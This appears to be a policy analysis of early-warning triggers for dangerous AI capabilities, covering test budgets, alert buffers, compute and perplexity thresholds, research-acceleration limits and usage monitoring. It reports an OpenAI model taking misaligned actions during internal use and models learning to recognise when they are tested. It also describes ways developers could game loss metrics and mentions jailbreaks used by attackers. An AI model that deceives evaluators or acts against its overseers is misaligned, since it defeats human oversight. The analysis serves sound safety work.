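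The result is some evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weaker evidence than it looks from the headline figures. Only nine people finished the three tasks, so the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the completion rate. A company that had set its alert level at a doubling could not have concluded from this trial that the models were below that level.

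Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work ended, by which time developers had released stronger models. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it drew on early results from the same trial, whose participants had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trials of computer work don't need a laboratory, but they can't detect whether participants would contaminate their cell cultures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten novices without a scientific background on biology questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience on longer coding tasks.

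Benchmarks are more practical to run often as alerts, while trials are better for checking what a benchmark score means. If a trial finds that models scoring 60% give novices no real help, the company has a reason to raise the score that triggers an alert. It should then repeat the trial with stronger models, because the relation between score and help may change.

### How hard to push the model

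A test shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. If a model refuses an exercise because of its safety training, or runs out of time, the result looks like inability. An attacker might get round the refusal or give the model more time. Testers therefore need to separate refusals from real failures. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the computing budget for running a model affects its test results. They work mainly at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and allowed them far more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than testers usually do. The models could also submit up to 999 answers and summarise their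 earlier work to save space.

On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the token budget from one million to ten million increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, going from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. A larger budget added only 0.3 points on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure their full ability.

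Some of the gains came from repeated attempts, which added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. Whether a dangerous-capability test should include this feedback depends on the threat model. Someone breaking into a network quickly finds out whether an attack has worked, but someone growing a pathogen may have no reliable way to check. The researchers also gave credit if any of the attempts was correct, which overstates the help to a user who can't tell which answer is right.

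How much budget is enough? McFadyen and colleagues looked at how fast the score was still rising at the limit:

growth per tenfold increase in budget = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

If a model scores 50% with 25 million tokens and 53% with 50 million, its score grows by 3 / log₁₀ 2, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers considered growth below one point weak. A developer could raise the token budget until growth falls below that level, or until the cost exceeds what the attackers in its threat model could pay.

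AISI found that across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, the fewest tokens any model needed to complete a task tended to rise with the time the task takes a human expert. A fixed token budget therefore limits the length of task a model can complete in a test, however capable the model is.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. Google gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the challenge in *n* attempts is

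1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 98% in 200. Two equally capable models can therefore get very different scores if testers give one of them more attempts.

How testers divide the budget also matters. In a test of AI research skills, Google split 32 hours into sixteen two-hour attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a budget over several shorter runs helped least on tasks where a model's work accumulates in a lasting environment, such as a folder of code. So one long run might have produced a better result on some of Google's tasks.

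Google acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous abilities, and says its tests should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for automated AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that than Google does.

### Setting the alert level

A developer can calculate how large its safety buffer needs to be. If a model's ability doubles at a steady rate,

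alert level = danger level × share of ability the tests reveal ÷ 2^(months between tests ÷ doubling time in months).

Suppose ability doubles every four months and the company tests every six months. Between tests, ability can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the tests also reveal only half of the model's ability, the company must set the alert at 0.5 / 2.8, or about 18%, of the danger level.

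For this calculation, the company needs a scale on which doubling has a clear meaning. One such scale is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Suppose an attack on the water utility takes an expert 40 hours. The company should then set the alert at about 7 hours, because a model that measures just under 7 hours can really do tasks of almost 14 hours, and six months later its successor can do tasks of almost 40.

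The company's 40 exercises may all be short, so a model that solves 7 of them has not necessarily reached 18% of the dangerous ability. The company has to time experts on the exercises and work out which score corresponds to a horizon of 7 hours. Its alert threshold of 20 exercises is suitable only if it matches that horizon.

The doubling time is uncertain too. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI's estimate in November 2025 had been 8 months, and that newer models were ahead of the revised trend. The table below shows how the alert level changes with these figures and the time between tests, assuming that the tests reveal half of the model's ability.

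| Doubling time | Time to cover | Growth in that time | Alert level, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 1.7-fold | 30% |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | 2.4-fold | 21% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 18% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 30% |
| 4 months | 9 months | 4.8-fold | 11% |

A developer that relied on the November estimate would have set its alert at 30% when it needed to be at 21%. The last row covers a company that tests every six months and then needs another three months to build its safeguards. It has to count both periods because the model can keep improving while the engineers work.

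Better elicitation can change the doubling time itself. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reported that AISI measured a doubling every 40 to 50 days when it allowed models 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days otherwise. At the faster rate, ability would grow between 13-fold and 24-fold in six months, so the alert would have to be at 4% to 8% of the danger level even if the tests revealed the models' full ability. With a buffer that large, it makes more sense to test more often than every six months.

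The assumption that tests reveal half of a model's ability is also unlikely to hold for long. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget can understate ability more with each generation. The company should re-estimate this share whenever it tests a new generation.

An early alert also has drawbacks. If all the assumptions in the 18% example are right, the alert goes off six months before the model becomes dangerous. If the tests in fact miss nothing, it goes off ten months before, and the company may restrict a useful product for four extra months.

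### How much a score of 12 out of 20 reveals

Suppose the water company saves money by running 20 of its exercises, and the model solves 12. The score is 60%, but with a different sample of 20 similar exercises it might have been higher or lower. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11.

Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 38% to 82% for the model's true success rate. The alert level is half of the exercises, so the true rate could be well below or far above it. If the true rate is 60%, the model will score below 10 of 20, and so not trigger the alert, about 13% of the time. If it is 40%, the model will score 12 or more about 6% of the time.

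If the model solved the same proportion of 80 exercises, the range would narrow to 49–71%. But the exercises must be different enough to count as separate evidence. Running the same 20 exercises four times would show how consistent the model is on them, but little about how it would do on others.

When more exercises are too expensive, the company can compare the alert level with the top of the score's range instead of the score itself. A model that scores 8 of 20 would then set off the alert, since its range extends to about 62%. This rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer and gives it a reason to pay for a larger test. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution. It explained that "clearly ruling out" the higher level of risk was not possible (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs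 actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*).

### When Google tests, and what its alerts have led to

In its first framework, of May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 instead requires a full assessment before a new leading model's first external release. Google repeats the assessment for a later version if it is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether to repeat it, Google runs cheaper automated tests after each round of later-stage training. The newer schedule avoids repeating expensive tests on models that have barely changed. But a developer that tests at releases must guess how large the next jump in ability will be before it can calculate a buffer.

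Scores can rise sharply from one model generation to the next. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of Google's 12 hard hacking challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of the 11, the model used an unintended shortcut. Experts read the records, concluded that it could probably have solved those challenges properly, and counted them as solved. The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold.

Google had expected its models to outgrow these challenges and had already commissioned 13 harder ones, each of which simulates a complete attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the Critical level, but kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. Commissioning the harder tests early was sensible, because otherwise Google would have had an alert and no good way to investigate it. Still, a score of zero on 13 challenges leaves some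 doubt. A model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would score zero about 5% of the time. Success on complete attacks can also rise steeply once a model becomes reliable at the separate steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached a cybersecurity alert threshold before Gemini 3 Pro did. According to a Google document excerpted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it, again without reaching the Critical level. An alert that every new model triggers may be correct each time, but it no longer helps the company tell the models apart. The decision then depends on the harder test, which needs its own alert level.

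In the weapons domain, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the Critical level. Further analysis satisfied the company that it had not. Google then revised its method to focus on expected real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than its predecessors on one set of biology questions. The new method may well be more accurate, but a company that changes its method should score the old and new models with both methods, so that others can see how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

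Google kept the general procedure in 2026. The cybersecurity part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, assessment against the Critical level, elicitation and independent testing.

### Failures without a strategist

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. The sign is that a new model does clearly better at harder work but scores about the same as the old one. Google retired several hacking tests because they added little to the results of its main set. In Amazon's study, one indicator checked whether the model had given technical instructions in more than 70% of cases, and it had done so in at least 96% in every domain. That indicator would barely change even if the next model were much more dangerous. A test can also be too hard to tell models apart, as when several models of different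 ability all score zero. Developers can reduce both problems by including tasks of widely varying difficulty and preparing harder ones before they are needed.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose the model has the skill to solve 40% of the water company's 40 exercises, or 16. If it has also memorised the answers to ten of them, it will score about 22 and set off a false alarm. The company can detect this by testing the model on new exercises of the same difficulty, where it would still solve only 40%. Rewording the old exercises may also expose memorised answers.

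Contamination can cause misses as well, especially if a developer judges new models by comparing them with old ones. If memorised answers raised the score of an older model that was safe to release, a newer and more dangerous model could score lower and appear safer. The developer would need to run both models on the new exercises before drawing a conclusion.

Some tests measure knowledge when the danger depends on carrying out a task, so a model's scores can overstate what people achieve with it. AISI reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at writing laboratory protocols. Yet in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models ordered their materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences. The way the novices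 used the models may have been part of the problem, so a more practised user, or a stronger model that needs less guidance, could get further.

A model can also gain abilities after its release without further training if someone gives it better tools or lets it run longer. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, then found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and solved some tasks for the first time. A developer can detect such gains by continuing to test its released models with the latest tools and larger budgets. If an old model's score rises, the original result understated what the model can now do.

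Google tries to anticipate this by testing models with the tools and running budgets that people are likely to use. But its rule for repeating a full assessment refers to new versions of a model, so a better tool built around an unchanged model might not trigger one. The company's monitoring after release could still reveal the improvement. Alternatively, a developer can allow for later tools in its buffer. If they might double what the model can do, the alert in the earlier example would have to drop from 18% to 9% of the danger level. Allowing for later tools matters most for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because it cannot withdraw the model once better tools appear.

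## Compute, training loss and the pace of research as triggers

Tests of dangerous skills are expensive, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Governments and developers have therefore set or proposed triggers based on figures that a company can collect while it builds a model: how much computation it uses for training, how well the model predicts text after its first training stage, and how quickly one generation of models follows another. A model's training compute also stays the same however the model behaves in a test. But all these figures are only indirectly connected with danger, and a developer can weaken the connection by changing how it builds its models.

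### Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are those in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The hardware offers a way to check this. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, reach the same total in 26 days. The company can work out both figures before it starts training, so a compute threshold gives earlier notice than any test of the finished model.

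The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Three more days of training would take the model in the example over this threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) described them as current law in November 2026. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add models that used less compute.

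California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Both laws use compute to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, without treating a large training run as proof of danger.

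Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the size of this gain. They took a public model design and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations set in 2024 would have to be lowered to about 3 × 10²⁴ by 2026 to cover a model of the same ability. The largest training runs in the experiment were a million times smaller than the EU threshold, so the rate for leading models could be quite different.

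Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations by the gain in efficiency. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for repeating tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google's first framework aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase. Suppose a company trains its next model with three times as many operations, using methods that are 1.9 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown 5.7-fold, which would require new tests under Anthropic's rule but not under Google's.

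The gain in efficiency is hard to measure. Patel and Han had to compare their models by benchmark scores instead of training loss, because the models had trained on different data. A developer that changes its training data has the same problem. It needs test results to calculate its effective compute, even though effective compute is meant to determine when it tests.

### More ability from the same training compute

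Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company has a model with 500 billion parameters that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The company uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²⁴ in all. It then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including the solutions, which takes another 6 × 10²³ operations. The small model may gain much of the large one's skill with a total of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the EU threshold. That total already includes the computation used to produce synthetic training data, which the AI Act counts. The small model would exceed the threshold only if the rule also counted the large model's training.

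A regulator can count the operations used for reinforcement learning, as California does, but each may add far more or far less ability than an operation used for predicting text, so models with the same total can be very different. Neither law counts the computation that a model uses once people are running it. McFadyen and colleagues' experiments with larger token budgets showed how much this can add to a model's scores.

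The most relevant evidence on whether developers deliberately stay just under the limits comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reported him saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. If he counted the later training stages too, most of that year's Claude models fell outside California's definition.

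That does not show that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Economists who study tax avoidance look for an unusual number of incomes just below a tax threshold, and the equivalent here would be a cluster of models at around 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that had found ways to train with less compute would probably produce models far below the limit. But the motive matters little for early warning, because a threshold meant to single out the most capable models now misses many of them.

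### OpenAI's proposal for common limits on training loss

Training loss measures the result of a developer's computation, so it captures efficiency gains that a count of operations leaves out. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to track and compare how well their models predict.

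The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, its log-perplexity on those three tokens is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3, or about 0.80. A lower value means better prediction.

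OpenAI published results for 13 models, measured on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table gives the approximate figures Aubard reported and the geometric mean probability that each implies for the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent model that Pachocki does not name | 0.76 | 47% |
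| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that range but does not know what they will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. David Manheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki proposes that by the time anyone first uses such models, developers should have shared norms for evaluating them, attacking one another's safety cases and publishing results. He also proposes that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached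 a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki did not give a number for the first limit, and no other company had signed up. But unlike most frameworks, the proposal applies to abilities that nobody has thought of yet. A capability test can detect only the danger it was designed for.

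In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, there would be about five or six months of warning, the time OpenAI would take to get from 0.76 to the range of 0.68–0.70. At the older rate, there would be roughly three years.

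Even a steady decline in loss does not necessarily mean a steady increase in ability. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor, and Pachocki does not know what that floor is for this code. If it were 0.60, a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.20, the same drop would remove only a seventh.

### Why one number means different things at different companies

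Developers split text into tokens in different ways. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model with shorter tokens has less to guess at each step, so its loss per token is lower even if it predicts the text no better. Manheim, a co-author of the paper on the four forms of Goodhart's law, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI models that predict text equally well.

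The remedy is to measure the loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how a company cuts the text up:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

Suppose two companies report a loss of 0.76 per token. If the first company's tokens average four bytes, its model needs 0.76 / (0.693 × 4), or 0.27 bits per byte. If the second company's tokens average three bytes, its model needs 0.37 bits per byte, so it is much worse at predicting the text. It would have to reach a loss of 0.57 per token to match the first model. A limit of 0.70 per token for both companies would stop the second well before it caught up with the first.

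OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that the post was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, but it would also have to cover OpenAI's own history. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the published series may not allow for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, a model that would have scored 0.86 with the old ones would score 0.90, which would hide real progress.

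Differences in data are harder to remove. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, observes that the loss also depends on the text sample, and OpenAI's sample is private code, so no rival can run the same measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the related worry that recent models simply train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for the tokenisers. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which is somewhat reassuring. Developers could therefore probably agree to measure loss on new public text without losing much, provided they chose the text after training ended.

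### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and called loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, he gave three reasons why loss would make a poor basis for a limit.

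Training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
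| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern: three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, though their losses were nearly identical. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", so a high loss is poor evidence that a model is not capable.

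Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make the loss look worse. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.69, inside Pachocki's range. The company trains it to expect the wrong formatting in places that make up 1% of the test text, so that the loss on those tokens is 8. The average becomes 0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 8, or 0.76, and the model appears well short of the range while its useful skills are intact. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which may be very capable but has infinite loss. Manheim thinks the loss of a pretrained model is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that sabotage is trivial if the developer knows the test data. Here too, it would help if someone other than the developer chose the test text after training.

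The remaining objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly designed cap could therefore slow the growth of one indicator while increasing the danger.

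Ivanov's study of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 gives an idea of how much a cap might slow progress. It estimates how the models' capability scores depend on loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best models in this group, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies working under a cap would also move their best researchers to the uncapped stages.

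These objections are much stronger against a cap than against an alert. If a loss of 0.70 led only to closer testing, a company would gain less by hiding it, and a capable model with a higher loss could still set off a different alert. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for such additional alerts. Kaplan proposes three such measurements: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work within the companies and verify the results.

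### Thresholds for automated research

AI research could speed up if models do more of the work, and a company's safety tests might then fall behind its models. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for this danger, which a model reaches by meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and does so "sustainably for several months".

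A critique on LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out how late the lagging indicator comes. The calculation is

progress before the trigger = speed-up × time the speed-up has lasted.

If "several months" means six, the company will have made 5 × 6 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it must halt. With a new generation every four weeks, it will have produced six or seven generations in those six months. The critique assumes that research jumps from normal speed to five times normal speed overnight. If it accelerates steadily over a year, research averages three times normal speed that year, adding 36 months of progress. The company would then have made 66 months of 2024-pace progress in 18 months. Each further month that a committee spends examining the evidence adds another five months of progress.

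OpenAI presumably requires several months because a single quick success could be luck. A shorter period would produce more false alarms, but waiting does more harm when the speed-up is larger, so a better rule would require a shorter period for a larger measured speed-up. For example, a company might act after six months at double speed, but after one month at five times the usual speed.

The leading indicator should make up for the delay, but the framework does not say how to test for a superhuman research scientist. And once a model is better than the best human researchers, the acceleration may already be under way. The critique suggests a halt when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two months. This threshold is precise, and an outside organisation, METR, would measure whether models had reached it. However, the test would require building and timing many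 two-month tasks, which would be slow and expensive.

Anthropic's threshold is lower and requires AI to double the rate of progress, so that two years of progress fit into one. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If a measure such as effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it must instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Expected progress also counts, so Anthropic need not wait a full year.

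A doubling is also harder to distinguish from noise. The LessWrong critique cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that pretraining methods double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a range that extends about 1.8-fold either side of its middle. To measure a speed-up, a company must compare two such estimates, one for the baseline period and one for the present. If their errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. A measured fivefold speed-up could then be anything from 2.2-fold to 11-fold, all of which would be alarming, but a measured doubling could mean no speed-up at all. The critique says that even a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error, but on these figures that concern applies more to Anthropic's threshold than to OpenAI's.

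### How the baseline moves the result

Every speed-up is calculated against an earlier pace, so a company can change the result by choosing a different period or a different measure of progress. OpenAI's loss figures illustrate both effects.

| Baseline | Fall in loss per year | Pace since February 2026, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 7 times |
| GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, about four years | 0.06 | 2.7 times |
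| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about one year | 0.08 | 2 times |

OpenAI has exceeded a fivefold speed-up for several months against the first baseline, but against the last it has only returned to about twice the pace of 2022. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the milder reading, since the acceleration would mostly be catching up and need not have much to do with AI doing the research. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires that the model cause the improvement, so the company would have to estimate how fast its researchers would have gone without the model.

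How a company measures progress matters just as much. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, from o1 to o3, involved almost no change in loss, so a company that measured its pace by loss would have recorded almost no progress. The reverse has happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that OpenAI's loss has departed from its earlier trend while two general indices of capability have not. METR's proposed explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model could be much better at prediction without gaining as much from thinking for longer.

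Kaplan's capability scores put both companies' thresholds on one scale. The step from o1 to o3 was 6.5 points. OpenAI's example implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024, or 17 points a year. That is close to the 16.6 that Ivanov quotes as Epoch's estimate for leading models. Doubling that pace would mean 34 points a year, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would mean about 85. The conversion is rough because a point near the top of the scale may represent more or less progress than one lower down.

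For comparison, METR studied how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, and published a chart of the company's models on a version of this index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, cites a trend of 29 points a year from the chart, about 1.7 times the 2024 pace. dprkay also redrew the chart with different selections of models. One version that fitted the data well had a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Both estimates are below a doubling, but close enough that a different choice of models or starting date could put Anthropic above it.

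Outsiders have little chance of settling this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Unreleased models add to the difficulty. Anthropic's loss curve includes internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which is well ahead of anything the company has released. A pace calculated from public releases would miss that advance, and a developer could keep the public figure low by holding models back while its researchers used them.

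Anthropic has responded to the prospect of faster research, although no one has settled how to measure it. According to Faisal, the company delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concern about AI improving itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Companies could do this without estimating the speed-up, and the wait would have a larger effect the more a model accelerated research. If a new model would raise the pace of research to five times its 2024 level, a company that waited 30 days would forgo four months of progress at the 2024 pace. If the model would only double the pace, the company would forgo one month. The company would still have to define when training ends, because its researchers could start using an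 unfinished version and keep the training run open.

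## Usage data and incidents as triggers

Capability tests and training figures describe a model before most people have used it. Once it is in use, a developer can also monitor what people do with it and what it does on its own. Most of these signs are lagging indicators, but they come from real attackers and working conditions, which testers can only imitate. A developer that publishes its model for download gives up most of this evidence because the model runs on other people's computers.

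### One account or the whole model

Most usage signals lead to action against one account or one session. Some also give a reason to strengthen the safeguards for everyone.

| Signal | Action on one account or session | Reason to act on the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that a filter flags | Block the answer, review the account | Harmful requests regularly get past the filter |
| Banned accounts | The ban itself | Unrelated users misuse the model in the same way |
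| Threat-intelligence cases, in which investigators trace a criminal or state operation | Ban the group, warn its victims | The model did work that it had failed to do in tests |
| Share of the company's research done by AI | None | Models do more, or work more independently, than the safeguards allow for |
| Incidents, in which a model or user causes harm or nearly does | Stop the session | The same failure could happen in other sessions |

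A trigger for the whole model should count the times its safeguards failed and ignore the attempts they stopped. Suppose a thousand people ask the water company's model how to disable a pumping station, and the filter blocks them all. The company should look into those accounts, but its safeguards worked. If five unconnected people get past the filter and receive usable plans, banning them will not fix the filter.

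In each of two cases that Anthropic published in 2025, it banned the accounts involved and improved the automated screening it applies to other users. In August, the company reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them.

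A model's own misbehaviour can have the same effect. OpenAI found that a model built for long tasks had taken misaligned actions during internal use. It built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI also changed the model's training, because the model retained instructions less reliably over long tasks. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those cases in mind.

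The frameworks allow for this kind of evidence but don't specify how much is enough. Anthropic lists threat intelligence among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, as a way to keep assessing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It does not say how many successful jailbreaks would call for stronger protections. Google also monitors its models after release and can update their safeguards and safety cases in response.

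### Why most flags are false alarms

Serious misuse is rare, which limits what a count of flags can show. Suppose that one conversation in a million is harmful, that a filter flags 99% of harmful conversations, and that it also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100 million conversations, the result would be:

| | Conversations | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 99,999,900 | about 100,000 |

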